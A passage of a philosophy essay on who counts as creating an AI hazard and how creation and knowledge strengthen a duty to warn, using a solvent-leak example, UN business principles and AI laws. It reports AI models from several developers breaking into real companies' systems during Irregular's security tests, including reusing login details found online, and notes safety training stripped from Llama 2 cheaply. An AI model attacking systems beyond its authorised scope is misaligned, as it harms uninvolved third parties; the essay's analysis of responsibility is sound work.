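A creator could be defined as anyone without whom the hazard would not exist. This definition covers companies that hardly seem to be creators. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so without it frontier models would probably have arrived years later. Yet ASML seems less closely connected to a model's dangers than the company that trained it, which has several competitors. The definition can also exclude everyone who contributed. The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where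 a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every plate, no single bandit leaves anyone noticeably hungrier, but the villagers have no lunch. A developer's small investors could similarly each argue that their own money made no noticeable difference.

Another test is whether the contributor started the harmful process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foot counted both starting a harmful sequence and keeping one going as doing harm. A person can do harm without moving. In one of Bennett's examples, a man finds himself sitting on a woman's chest, and she will suffocate unless he shifts his weight.

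Training a dangerous model starts a sequence of events that can lead to harm, but selling a chip normally doesn't, since the buyer could use it to forecast the weather. A cloud company is harder to classify because it supplies machines and electricity for as long as the model runs. If it learned that a customer's model was attacking hospitals and left the servers on, it would be keeping the attack going.

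AI models often harm people because someone other than the developer, such as a criminal, decided to misuse them. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate. This seems reasonable for anyone who makes something dangerous and can foresee that others will want to misuse it, even though a developer might say that the criminal started the harm. It is much less reasonable for researchers who published a general method, because other people had to make many further decisions before anyone had a dangerous model.

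Stapleton's proposal to base duties on control would cover developers that keep their models on their own servers. It works badly when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. The developer gives up control because it cannot recall the copies, but it would be odd if this ended its duties. The model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, would instead make the developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any downstream version for five years after release. Control works more like the ability to help, which Väyrynen treats as a condition. It determines whether a creator can still stop the hazard or can only warn people about it.

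Foresight can't be necessary either, if people can create hazards without fault. The eight researchers who described the transformer in 2017, most of them at Google, were mainly trying to improve machine translation. Nearly all large language models now use their design. Their lack of foresight protects them from blame, as Burke's ignorance protects him, but it doesn't change what they contributed.

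Profit is a poor test on its own. Doyle didn't spill the solvent, but he would sell many more test kits if the town heard about it. Profit may matter when combined with control, though. Quinn imagined a passenger who could stop her train before it crushes someone tied to the tracks, but lets it run because she wants to reach her destination. Quinn thinks the passenger kills the person, because the train is acting as her agent. If she had let it run for some other reason, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, he thinks she would only have allowed the death.

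An investor who could halt a dangerous training run but wants the returns is in a similar position to this passenger, whereas a pension fund with a tiny stake could not halt it. However, it is strange that the passenger's motive should determine whether her failure to pull the brake is a killing. Her motive seems to show how badly she behaved, not whether she created the danger.

The best of these tests is therefore whether someone started or sustained the process. It must still allow for degrees of contribution, because an engineer who designs a training run and a bank that finances it don't contribute equally.

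### Cause, contribute and directly linked

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, already apply a scale of this kind to companies. They distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a business relationship. A company that causes harm must stop and help to put it right. A company that contributes must end its contribution, help to repair the damage, and use any influence it has over the others involved. A company that is only directly linked must use its influence and consider ending the relationship, but it doesn't have to provide a remedy itself.

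In examples from a UN human rights office guide, a retailer contributes to abuses if it changes an order at the last minute without moving the deadline, and so pushes its supplier to break labor standards. It is directly linked to an abuse if the supplier breaks its contract by sending embroidery out to children working at home.

John Ruggie, who wrote the principles, explained in 2017 that contribution and linkage lie on a continuum. A company's place on it depends on how much it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known, and what it did to reduce the danger. A cloud company could therefore start out directly linked to an attack and become a contributor by ignoring repeated complaints.

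The table applies the five tests and the UN scale to a frontier model that could do serious harm. It describes typical members of each group, and individual cases will differ. The principles cover only businesses, so the entries for individuals are analogies.

| Contributor | Makes a difference | Starts or sustains the process | Has control | Could foresee harm | Profits | Place on the UN scale |
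|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that trains the model | Yes, though a rival might build something similar | Yes | Yes, unless it releases the weights | Yes | Yes, or hopes to | Causes accidents; contributes to misuse |
| Chip suppliers | A lot, for the leading firms | No | Little after the sale | In general terms | Yes | Directly linked |
| Cloud suppliers | Some | Can sustain it | Can cut off service | In general terms | Yes | Directly linked; contributes if it ignores known harm |
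| Investors | Little each, except main backers | Rarely | Main backers have some | In general terms | Hope to | Directly linked; contributes if it pushes for haste |
| Researchers who published the methods | Sometimes a lot | Only remotely | No | Seldom | Seldom directly | At most a remote contribution |
| Those who release open weights | Yes | Yes | They give it up | Yes | Sometimes | Contributes to misuse |
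| Those who modify open weights | Depends on the change | Yes, for dangers they add | Only over their own copies | Yes, for their own changes | Sometimes | Causes or contributes to what they add |
| Deployers | Yes, for their own uses | Yes, for their own uses | Over how they use it | Often in detail | Usually | Causes or contributes, depending on the use |
| Testing contractors | Little for the model, a lot for a test | Only for dangers that tests create | Over the test environment | Yes | Usually | Causes or contributes during a test |
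| Employees | Usually little each | As part of the company | Little, except for leaders | Often | Salary, often shares | A share of the company's contribution |

The tests can give very different results, as the chip suppliers' row shows. A leading chip designer may affect the pace of AI more than any single developer does, and earn more from it, without deciding what any model learns. It therefore has strong reasons to use its influence over its customers, but it would have little to admit about its own conduct if a model went wrong.

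A company can train a model only through its employees, so they cannot all be bystanders. The researcher who plans the training has a much larger share in creating it than the accountant who pays the electricity bill. A junior engineer whose work anyone on the team could have done has a smaller share than the executive who decided to go ahead, but still has some.

### The argument that someone else would have built it

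Nearly every contributor can say that AI would have arrived without them. If one company had not trained a model, a competitor would have trained a similar one a few months later. The world would then face the same hazard, so it can seem wrong to say that the company created the hazard.

Frances Howard-Snyder gives the example of Franz, an SS officer who tortures a man to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. In another example, an assassin named Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, watches from across the street, ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Both victims would have died even if their killers had refused to act, but Franz and Sassan plainly killed them. Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's presence does not make Franz's act less wrong.

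AI developers do not intend to hurt anyone, but intention isn't what makes these men the killers. Abbott leaked the solvent into the well, even though another manufacturer might have rented the workshop in her place, used the same make of tank and leaked the same amount.

A company that builds a dangerous model creates a hazard even if another company would have built one anyway. Suppose Sassan kills Victor, and Baxter would have shot Victor if Sassan had not. If Baxter's readiness meant that Sassan did not kill Victor, then nobody did, since Baxter never fired. By the same reasoning, several companies could each build a dangerous model and point to the others, and none of them would count as having created the hazard.

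Bennett replied to the Sassan case that Victor would have died later if Sassan hadn't killed him. The reply doesn't save Bennett's theory, because we can imagine a version of the case in which Baxter would have fired at exactly the same moment. But real competitors rarely reach the same point at exactly the same time. If a developer reaches a dangerous capability six months before anyone else, people have six months less to prepare for it.

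The competitor may also exist partly because of the first company. In 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if humanity was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with others that year, and former OpenAI staff later founded Anthropic.

The argument has more force when someone is deciding whether to build at all. Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who can take a job developing chemical weapons. George hates the idea, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and get more done. Some AI developers reason that the world is safer if careful companies lead. They may be right, but every company is likely to consider itself careful.

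Someone who creates a hazard for a good reason is still its creator, not a bystander, and has a creator's duty to disclose it. If George takes the job and a canister in his laboratory begins to leak, he has to warn the neighbors even if his rival would have leaked more. Likewise, Unruh's agent who had a good reason to hide poison in the teapot still has to warn the people about to drink from it.

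A creator might have to pay less if someone else would have taken its place. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a New Hampshire bridge, grabbed an electric company's wire and was electrocuted. The court reasoned that if he would have fallen to his death anyway, the company had deprived him of only a few moments of life. But the alternative there was a fall, and it would be harder to accept that a company should pay less because another company was ready to do the same thing.

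### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton has applied the replacement argument to himself. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have".

Few people have contributed more to modern AI than Geoffrey Hinton. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, a way of adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors, which developers still use to train frontier models. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built an image-recognition network that persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks. Google bought their company for $44 million, and Hinton worked at Google for the next ten years. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI.

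Hinton therefore made a large difference and profited from it. But other researchers had worked out versions of backpropagation earlier, and he had no control over what companies did with it. He also said in 2023 that he had long expected AI to take at least thirty to fifty years to become smarter than people. His decade at Google contributed more directly to today's hazards than his 1986 paper, whose contribution is remote.

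After winning a Nobel Prize in 2024, Hinton said he did not feel guilty, because in the same circumstances he would do the same again. He regretted his work only in the sense that it might turn out badly. His attitude is close to the one people expect of Williams's blameless lorry driver.

Hinton believes AI is dangerous, which would give him a reason to warn people even if he had worked in an unrelated field. His part in building AI makes it harder to justify giving one interview and then leaving the subject to others. Yann LeCun contributed on a similar scale, but his contribution can't require him to give a warning he believes is false. It does give him more reason than an outsider has to check whether he is wrong.

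### How the law defines a developer

Legislators need definitions that companies can apply without settling these arguments. Several laws use the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, because a company can estimate that number before training begins.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. The law presumes that a model is capable enough to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Regulators can also designate smaller models as systemic risks, based on factors such as their autonomy and how many businesses use them.

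Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

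This test measures effort, and a modifier can add a lot of danger with little effort. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from the largest chat model in Meta's Llama 2 series, using a single processor and less than $200. Anyone who published the modified model would have created a new hazard, a capable model that no longer refused harmful requests, while staying far below the one-third threshold.

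California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The law's heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same two figures after amendments in 2026. Illinois also has compute and revenue thresholds.

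Revenue has nothing to do with who created a hazard. A start-up with no customers creates the same danger as a rich company if it trains the same model. The revenue threshold makes more sense as a judgment about who can afford to comply, though it could exempt a small company with a very dangerous model from some of the rules it most needs. The compute threshold tracks creation more closely, but imperfectly, because better methods let companies build equally capable models with fewer operations.

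Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, if several frontier developers had worked on a model that caused a catastrophe, a victim could recover full damages from any of them. The developers would then share the cost according to how much each had contributed. The bill would exempt deployers, infrastructure providers and universities, and developers could not argue in their defense that the model had "acted on its own".

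Nuclear law in many countries similarly makes a plant's operator liable and spares the companies that supplied the reactor. Victims then know whom to sue, and only one company has to insure against the accident. These are practical reasons for choosing one defendant, and they don't show that the reactor suppliers, or the chip and cloud companies the bill spares, contributed nothing.

According to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, the Trump administration told developers in August 2026 that its planned voluntary safety tests would not cover open-weight models. Yet a developer can't take back released weights if a later test finds a problem.

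### Who created the hazard in Irregular's tests?

Irregular, the Tel Aviv security company that ran the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems, also tested models from Meta and Google in 2026. Those models entered real companies' systems too.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which a model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a made-up company. Because the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its target's name. In a handful of runs, models from several developers mistook that company's website for part of the test.

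Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Gemini guessed a password at the company with the matching name. It then searched the web, found login details for other companies in public files, and used those too. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another organization's systems in early July. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), the model accessed information and changed a website's database. An OpenAI model also broke into a real website during one of Irregular's tests.

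The companies explained the incidents differently. Meta's spokesman blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). Google's vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said that "the model acted appropriately". *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini had apparently detected that it was in the wrong systems and had taken no information. Irregular admitted "human oversight" in choosing the name but said nobody had instructed the models to attack the real site. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

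Most of these statements are about fault and leave open who created the hazard.

A creator must do more than make a difference to whether a hazard arises, or too many parties would count. The break-ins required a model that could hack, an instruction to attack, an open internet connection, and victims with weak defenses. Irregular noted that the site with the matching name lacked several common security practices. But a company with a weak password did not create the danger that someone else's AI model would attack it.

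Asking who started the process gives a better answer. Irregular wrote the scenario, built the network and ran the tests. Meta and Google had built the models and wanted to know how well they could attack. Developers sometimes also weaken a model's safeguards for such tests to measure its underlying ability (OpenAI, 2026). A letter published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how Meta authorizes reduced safeguards. The hazard required both the models and an open connection, and Irregular put them together with the developers' help.

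Irregular had most of the control. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that companies buying these tests rely on the tester's infrastructure, much of which they can't reach. Meta learned of its break-in only when Irregular told it. Still, before handing over a model that can hack, a developer can demand proof that the network is sealed. After the incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on isolation, monitoring and conditions for stopping a test.

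Both sides could have foreseen the danger. Irregular has said that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in ten thousand advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which helps explain why nobody noticed them sooner. But checking whether a machine was connected to the internet didn't require watching a simulation. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that this seemed like a problem to solve before selling the service.

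Evaluators and developers also both had something to gain. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes a California legislator's concern that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. Irregular has said it earns millions of dollars a year, and the developers wanted results before releasing their models.

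On the UN scale, Irregular comes closest to having caused the hazard. Meta and Google contributed to it, rather than being only directly linked to it, because they supplied the attacker. They may also have contributed by setting tight deadlines. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests, and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, cited time pressure when he discussed the error in November. If its customers insisted on those deadlines, they acted like the retailer in the UN guide that changes an order without changing the delivery date.

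In this case, the model's choice of targets does little to separate the developer from the harm. In its test, Irregular told the models to attack a company with a particular name, and ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said Gemini believed the real sites were part of the test. A model that attacks the wrong company because people gave it false information about its surroundings is not acting independently of those people.

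Irregular also argued that its customers' disclosures all referred to one underlying issue, not to materially separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that a shared cause does not make them a single incident. This matters for disclosure because the creators could remove the hazard by closing one connection, but they still had to tell each company that a model had entered about its own break-in. Meta may be right that Irregular made the mistake, and Google may be right that Gemini behaved well, but both would still have duties to those companies because the continuing-risk rule also covers blameless creators.

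## Whether two grounds make a stronger duty

Meta helped to create the hazard in Irregular's tests without knowing about it at the time. A frontier developer is more often in Abbott's position, because it created the hazard and also knows more about it than anyone else. There are at least four views of what someone in that position owes:

- Only the stronger ground counts, and the other one changes nothing.
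- The grounds add, so Abbott's duty is as strong as a creator's and an informed bystander's put together.
- The grounds interact, so how much one of them matters depends on the other.
- Each ground brings different duties, so Abbott owes more things than Castro does but owes none of them more strongly.

Creating a hazard and knowing about it do not duplicate each other as grounds for a duty to disclose. If Abbott had not known about the leak, she would have had nothing specific to report, and if she had not caused it, the loss of her workshop might have excused her. Repeated promises make it plausible that only the stronger ground counts, since a man who promises twice to feed his neighbor's cat doesn't have to go to twice as much trouble for it, but his second promise merely duplicates the first.

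The view that each ground brings different duties explains why Castro had no further duty once she had sent her readings, while Abbott still had to drain the tank, treat the ground and pay. But Abbott's longer list of duties doesn't explain why she would need a much better excuse than Castro for not making the same telephone call.

The political philosopher David Miller asked who should put a bad situation right when several people could. In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) and a later book, *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), he looked for connections between those people and the victims. The book lists six: a person may have caused the harm, be to blame for it, be answerable for it through her choices even if she is not to blame, have benefited from it, be able to remedy it, or belong to the same community as the victims. One connection can be enough if nobody else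 has a stronger one, because Miller mainly wants the victims to have somebody in particular to turn to. If different connections point to different people, he has no formula for ranking them and thinks we have to judge which is stronger.

Abbott has several of these connections. Knowledge isn't on the list, but it is part of being able to help. Her connections make her the obvious person to act, but that doesn't mean she has to sacrifice more. If a beach has only one lifeguard, a rescue is clearly that lifeguard's job, but the lifeguard need not take greater risks than if there were two. Miller's account is more useful for deciding who should act than for measuring how much that person must give up.

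### Kagan's objection to adding and Kamm's reply

Suppose calling the waterworks would take Abbott and Castro five minutes each. If neither calls, both seem about equally inexcusable in staying silent, and we might conclude that creating a hazard makes no difference to the duty to warn. Rachels reasoned this way about the two drowned cousins.

Kagan (1988) argued in *The additive fallacy* that such reasoning is mistaken. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it assumes that a factor that matters at all must make a difference in every pair of otherwise identical cases. That would follow if an act's moral status were the sum of separate contributions from each factor. But other pairs of cases give the opposite result from Rachels's. For instance, Bob may drive past a boulder rolling towards Victor but may not push one onto him. If each pair proved something about killing in general,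 killing would be both worse than letting die and no worse. Kagan also asked why moral factors should be added and not, say, multiplied.

Kamm accepts that factors can interact. Under her principle of contextual interaction, a property can have different effects in different contexts. Killing might therefore be worse than letting die in Bob's case but no worse in the bathroom case.

Alastair Norcross (2008), in *Off Her Trolley?*, replied that this is too easy, because anyone who dislikes a pair of examples can find a feature the two cases share and claim that the result holds only where it is present. Both cousins in Rachels's examples drown in a bathroom, but it would be ridiculous to limit his conclusion to bathrooms. Someone who thinks a factor matters only in some cases has to explain why it doesn't matter in the others.

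To find such explanations, Kamm lists features that every case of letting die has but only some killings have. One is that the victim loses only life he would have had with the agent's help. If a killing is less bad when it has that feature, she takes this as evidence that letting die is better in itself. The method also works in reverse for Abbott. Her silence is a failure to help, but it shares an important feature with killing because she introduced the danger.

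Norcross objects that the method shows at most that the feature matters, and shows nothing about killing and letting die as such. In his example, even if a pint of Guinness a day is better for people than any other amount, a pint is not better than a glass, since some glasses hold a pint. The objection matters little here, because we want to know about the feature. We can ask how much it matters that the solvent was Abbott's, whether or not her silence resembles a killing in other respects.

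### When reasons add up

Shyam Nair's *How Do Reasons Accrue?* gives an example in which reasons do seem to add. You can cross a bridge only by paying a $25 toll, which gives you a reason of strength 25 not to cross. On the other side are a movie, which gives you a reason of strength 20 to cross, and a restaurant, which gives you a reason of strength 15. The toll outweighs either reason alone, but together they outweigh the toll.

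Now suppose the movie and the only sitting at the restaurant begin at the same time. You still have two reasons to cross, but together they are no stronger than the better one. Nair attributes this to the reasons to cross being derivative, meaning that they get their force from your reasons to see the movie and to eat. He suggests, as a first attempt, that non-derivative reasons add up when you can act on all of them together.

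Reasons can also overlap. Nair's *"Adding Up" Reasons* (2021) takes an example from the economist Itai Sher in which a treatment would prolong a patient's life by at least one year, and also by at least two. Both facts favor the treatment, but someone who added their full weights would count the first year twice.

Abbott's reasons for calling the town overlap in the same way. Like anyone else, she has a reason to spare people liver disease, and she also has a reason to stop her own solvent from causing it. One call would serve both aims, so they don't compete as the movie and the restaurant do. But they concern the same illness, so adding the full weight of each would count every patient twice. Creating the hazard seems more like multiplying than adding, because it gives the people who would fall ill a stronger claim on Abbott without giving her more illness to prevent.

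### A numerical illustration

Let *c* be what a warning would cost the person who gives it, and *B* the harm it could be expected to prevent, after subtracting the expected damage from a false alarm. Suppose that she has a duty to warn whenever

*c* ≤ *kB*.

She must be willing to bear a burden of up to *k* times the benefit, *B*. Having created the hazard raises *k*, and knowing more about a real danger raises *B*.

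The figures are invented, and dollars are a common unit for money, trouble and illness. *k* is 0.05 for a bystander and 0.4 for a creator. Abbott or Castro could give a specific warning that would prevent $1 million of harm. Burke and Doyle have no evidence of a leak, so they could say only that someone should test the well occasionally. That advice has a one in a thousand chance of preventing the same harm, so its expected benefit is $1,000.

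| Person | Position | *k* | *B* | Highest cost the person must bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle | Bystander who doesn't know | 0.05 | $1,000 | $50 |
| Burke | Creator who doesn't know | 0.4 | $1,000 | $400 |
| Castro | Bystander who knows | 0.05 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Abbott | Creator who knows | 0.4 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |

If calling the waterworks costs $100 in time and embarrassment, everyone except Doyle has to call. Burke only has to say that he uses solvent uphill. Castro may keep quiet if speaking would cost her a job worth $80,000 to her, but Abbott must speak even if it costs her a workshop worth $300,000.

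The other three views give Abbott a much lower limit. If only the stronger ground counted, her limit would be Castro's $50,000. It would also be $50,000 if her duty to warn came from her knowledge alone and creating the leak only gave her other duties, such as cleaning up. If the grounds were added, her limit would be $50,350, which is Doyle's $50 plus the $350 that being a creator adds for Burke and the $49,950 that knowing adds for Castro. Adding Burke's limit to Castro's would give $50,400, because it counts Doyle's $50 twice.

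A defender of addition could reply that creation should add more. But in an additive model, creation must add the same amount in every case. If it adds the $350,000 that separates Abbott from Castro, Burke must also be willing to pay about $350,000 to give general advice worth $1,000. If it adds only the $350 that seems reasonable for Burke, Abbott may let the town drink solvent to save her workshop. The problem remains with other figures, as long as people who create a hazard must sacrifice much more to prevent a great deal of harm than to prevent a little. The explanation Norcross asked for is that creation matters more when a warning would do more good, because it increases how much the creator must sacrifice for each dollar of that good.

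On this model, Abbott's limit is higher than either ground would produce alone when creation raises *k* and knowledge raises *B*. It exceeds the additive total by the product of the two increases, which here is 0.35 × $999,000 = $349,650. If either increase is zero, there is no excess. A creator who knows no more than the public has no more to disclose than anyone else, and a researcher whose published method contributed only remotely to a hazard may have a *k* close to a bystander's. If the town already knows everything Abbott could tell it, *B* is zero, and she has no duty to warn it again regardless of how much solvent she spilled.

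The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has defended additivity by arguing that when values seem to interact, we have probably listed the wrong ones. If someone wants to be rich and wants to be famous but would hate to be both, then not being both is one of the things he ultimately cares about. In the same way, we could give every creator a special reason to prevent harm from her own conduct, worth 35 percent of the harm her warning would prevent. For Abbott this comes to $350,000, and adding the $50,000 that any bystander would owe gives $400,000 again. Schwarz points out that additivity, understood this way, is compatible with any assignment of value to complete possibilities, so it does not conflict with the claim that creation and knowledge compound.

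Geoff Keeling raises a more technical problem in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*. He counts each factor as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, multiplies it by a weight, and asks whether the sum is at least zero. Suppose a person ought to act only if both of two factors are present. Either factor without the other must then leave the sum below zero, so *w*₁ − *w*₂ < 0 and *w*₂ − *w*₁ < 0. Adding these gives 0 < 0, which is impossible. If the sum has to exceed zero instead, the model can fit these cases but not those in which either factor is enough.

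The well example provides both kinds of case. When a call costs $100, either ground is enough to require some warning, and when it costs $80,000, only someone with both grounds must speak. Keeling argues that no plausible change to the additive model avoids his dilemma. But the cost of speaking is a reason against speaking, and if we weigh it against the grounds, how strong they must be to create a duty can differ between these cases. The dilemma therefore seems less serious for a duty to warn than the trouble over Burke's general advice.

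Moral strength is still less measurable than money. *Nair on adding up reasons*, a post on Schwarz's blog, expresses doubt that any single measure of a reason's strength is correct. Someone else could choose a *k* of 0.2 for creators, or let it fall as the sums grow. The illustration only shows how two grounds could produce a stronger duty without double counting.

### The double-counting objection

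A critic could still say that we have counted something twice. One reason is that developers know so much about their models because they built them. If their knowledge comes from creating the hazard, it may seem to be part of that ground and not a second one.

Evidence sometimes works this way. Suppose Castro's reading is ten times as likely if the water is poisoned as if it is clean, and a second laboratory gets an equally strong result with its own instrument. Together, the results are a hundred times as likely if the water is poisoned. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, each result has a strength of 1 and the pair has a strength of 2. According to Nair, two pieces of evidence add up on this scale if they are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. If the second laboratory had merely copied Castro's figure, its result would have added no evidence.

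But creating a hazard and knowing about it are grounds for a duty, not two pieces of evidence for one conclusion. Nair notes that even the mathematics of evidence doesn't carry over directly to reasons for action. If one fact is evidence for another, the second is also evidence for the first. Reasons for action need not work in both directions. For example, a promise to help is a reason to help, but helping need not be a reason to have promised.

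A creator's duty also doesn't depend on how they learned of the hazard. If an inspector had told Abbott about the split weld, she would owe the town the same call as she does after finding it herself. A company often knows about the dangers of something because it built it, but creating a hazard and knowing about it are still separate facts. CFC producers had been creating a hazard for decades before two outside chemists told them about it.

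The critic's other reason is better. Nobody can give a specific warning about a hazard without knowing something about it, so anyone who created a hazard and has a duty to give such a warning already has some knowledge. If we say that Abbott must warn the town because she created the leak and knows about it, we have already used her knowledge to explain why she has the duty, so we can't then call the duty stronger merely because she knows.

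In the illustration, this means that knowledge may raise *B* but must not also raise *k*. Once we have reached $400,000, we should not add more because Abbott knows about the hazard. A developer therefore owes what any equally well-informed creator would owe, and nothing extra for both knowing about the hazard and creating it. That can still be far more than either ground would require alone.

### What better knowledge changes

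Two creators can both know enough to give a warning, even if one knows much more. If Burke saw a damp patch on his floor, he could tell the town that something might have leaked. Abbott could tell it the chemical, the date and the quantity. A critic could correctly reply that better knowledge also gives bystanders more to report, as it would if Castro had tested ten houses instead of one. But disclosing each additional detail places a greater burden on a creator.

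Suppose Castro has already called and the town has stopped drinking from the well. Abbott's tank records would help doctors and engineers prevent another $100,000 of harm, but releasing them would cost her $20,000 in legal fees. Her limit is 0.4 × $100,000, or $40,000, so she has to release them. If Castro had a copy, and releasing it would cost her the same $20,000, her limit would be $5,000 and she could decline. So the creator of a hazard may have a duty to disclose a document that a bystander may withhold. Similarly, an AI developer could have a duty to publish test results that an outside evaluator could withhold, even if publication would cost both the same.

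Better knowledge can also require an earlier warning. If Abbott's gauge had shown the tank's level falling in April, she could have told the town then. Suppose the harm a warning would prevent falls by $20,000 each day that people drink the water. After two weeks it is $720,000, and Abbott's limit is $288,000, which is less than her workshop is worth. Under the formula alone, she would have escaped her duty by waiting. That can't be right, so the formula needs a companion rule that someone who delays must answer for the harm done in the meantime. Without that rule, the creator with the most advance notice would have the most to gain from staying silent.

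More knowledge doesn't always strengthen a duty to warn. If Abbott's records proved that the tank had held only rainwater that spring, *B* would fall to zero, although she might owe a worried town the reassuring news. Disclosing details that would help someone poison another well could do more harm than good. A warning also does less good if people don't believe it. Abbott would be easy to believe because she would be confessing to something that could ruin her. When a company announces that its own product is dangerously powerful, people may suspect that it is advertising, and it may have to supply evidence before the warning does much good.

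### How to tell whether a duty is stronger

The most direct way to measure the strength of the duty is by how much a person would have to sacrifice by speaking before we would excuse them for keeping quiet. We can then compare that threshold for two people who could give the same warning. Both must face the same danger and know the same things, or we will mistake a difference in *B* for a difference in *k*. The sacrifice must also be large enough that we might excuse one person and not the other. If the warning takes only a five-minute call, we can't tell whether Abbott's and Castro's duties differ in strength, because both have to make the call.

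Another measure of a duty's strength is which other duties it outweighs. If Castro had promised a client to keep her laboratory work secret, she would have at least some reason to hesitate before sending detailed readings. Hardly anyone would accept a delay from Abbott, even if she had promised an investor never to discuss the tank. But even a strong duty has limits. The woman who poisoned the teapot would not gain the right to run over a stranger by becoming more certain that the tea was poisoned.

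Blame is a less reliable guide to a duty's strength. Quinn holds that how much we blame someone for violating a right depends far more on the motive and the expected harm than on how hard the right is to override. If Castro kept quiet because she enjoyed the thought of the town falling ill, we might blame her more than Abbott, who kept quiet out of panic. Abbott's duty would still be stronger, because she would have to face a greater sacrifice to be excused from it.

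We can also look at what a person owes afterwards, but Abbott would owe the town a clean-up even if she had called within the hour. To isolate her duty to warn, we have to compare what she would owe if she called at once with what she would owe if she waited a month. Anything more she owes in the second case is for her silence, and we can then ask whether Castro would owe as much for the same delay. We could also apply Kamm's test of what losses we may impose on a wrongdoer to undo the harm. If the patients needed an expensive treatment and only one of the two women could pay for it, it would seem fairer to demand most of Abbott's savings than most of Castro's, even for the illness that either could have prevented by calling.

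These measures all rely on people's reactions to invented cases, and those reactions can be unstable. Norcross gave students the philosopher Peter Unger's example of a runaway trolley that would kill six people. Some students were given four options: do nothing, divert the trolley towards three people, block it with another trolley carrying two, or block it by sending a large man on motorized roller skates into its path. In each class, between 75 and 85 percent said it was at least permissible to send the man. Other students were given only the first and last options, and in all but one class most of them said they had to do nothing. Yet all the students agreed that the two extra options made no moral difference.

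Our verdict on Abbott could similarly depend on whether we thought about Castro first. The claim that a creator's duty is stronger is therefore safer than any figure for how much stronger it is. It is safest where several measures agree, as they do when Abbott would lose her workshop by speaking and a whole town would go on drinking solvent if she stayed silent.

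## Dangers that AI developers discover but did not create alone

Abbott's and Burke's workshops were the only sources of the solvent in the town's well. AI developers also learn of dangers that come partly from other people, such as a customer who talks about shooting someone, a flaw in another company's software, or a rival's model that helps criminals. In these cases the developer is partly a bystander, and how much it owes depends on how much of the danger it created. That share can be hard to settle even when everyone agrees on what the developer knew.

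### A dangerous user: Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, eighteen-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a British Columbia town of about 2,400 people. She then killed five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that eleven days later the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that OpenAI had shut down her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

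OpenAI had noticed the account because of its conversations about gun violence. The province alleges that the reviewers who read them thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible risk and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and that the company's leaders refused. OpenAI says it considered alerting the police but decided the case did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk. Van Rootselaar then used a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the shooting.

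In April, OpenAI's Sam Altman told the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". According to The Standard's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026), the company also said it would have reported the account under the stricter rules it adopted later.

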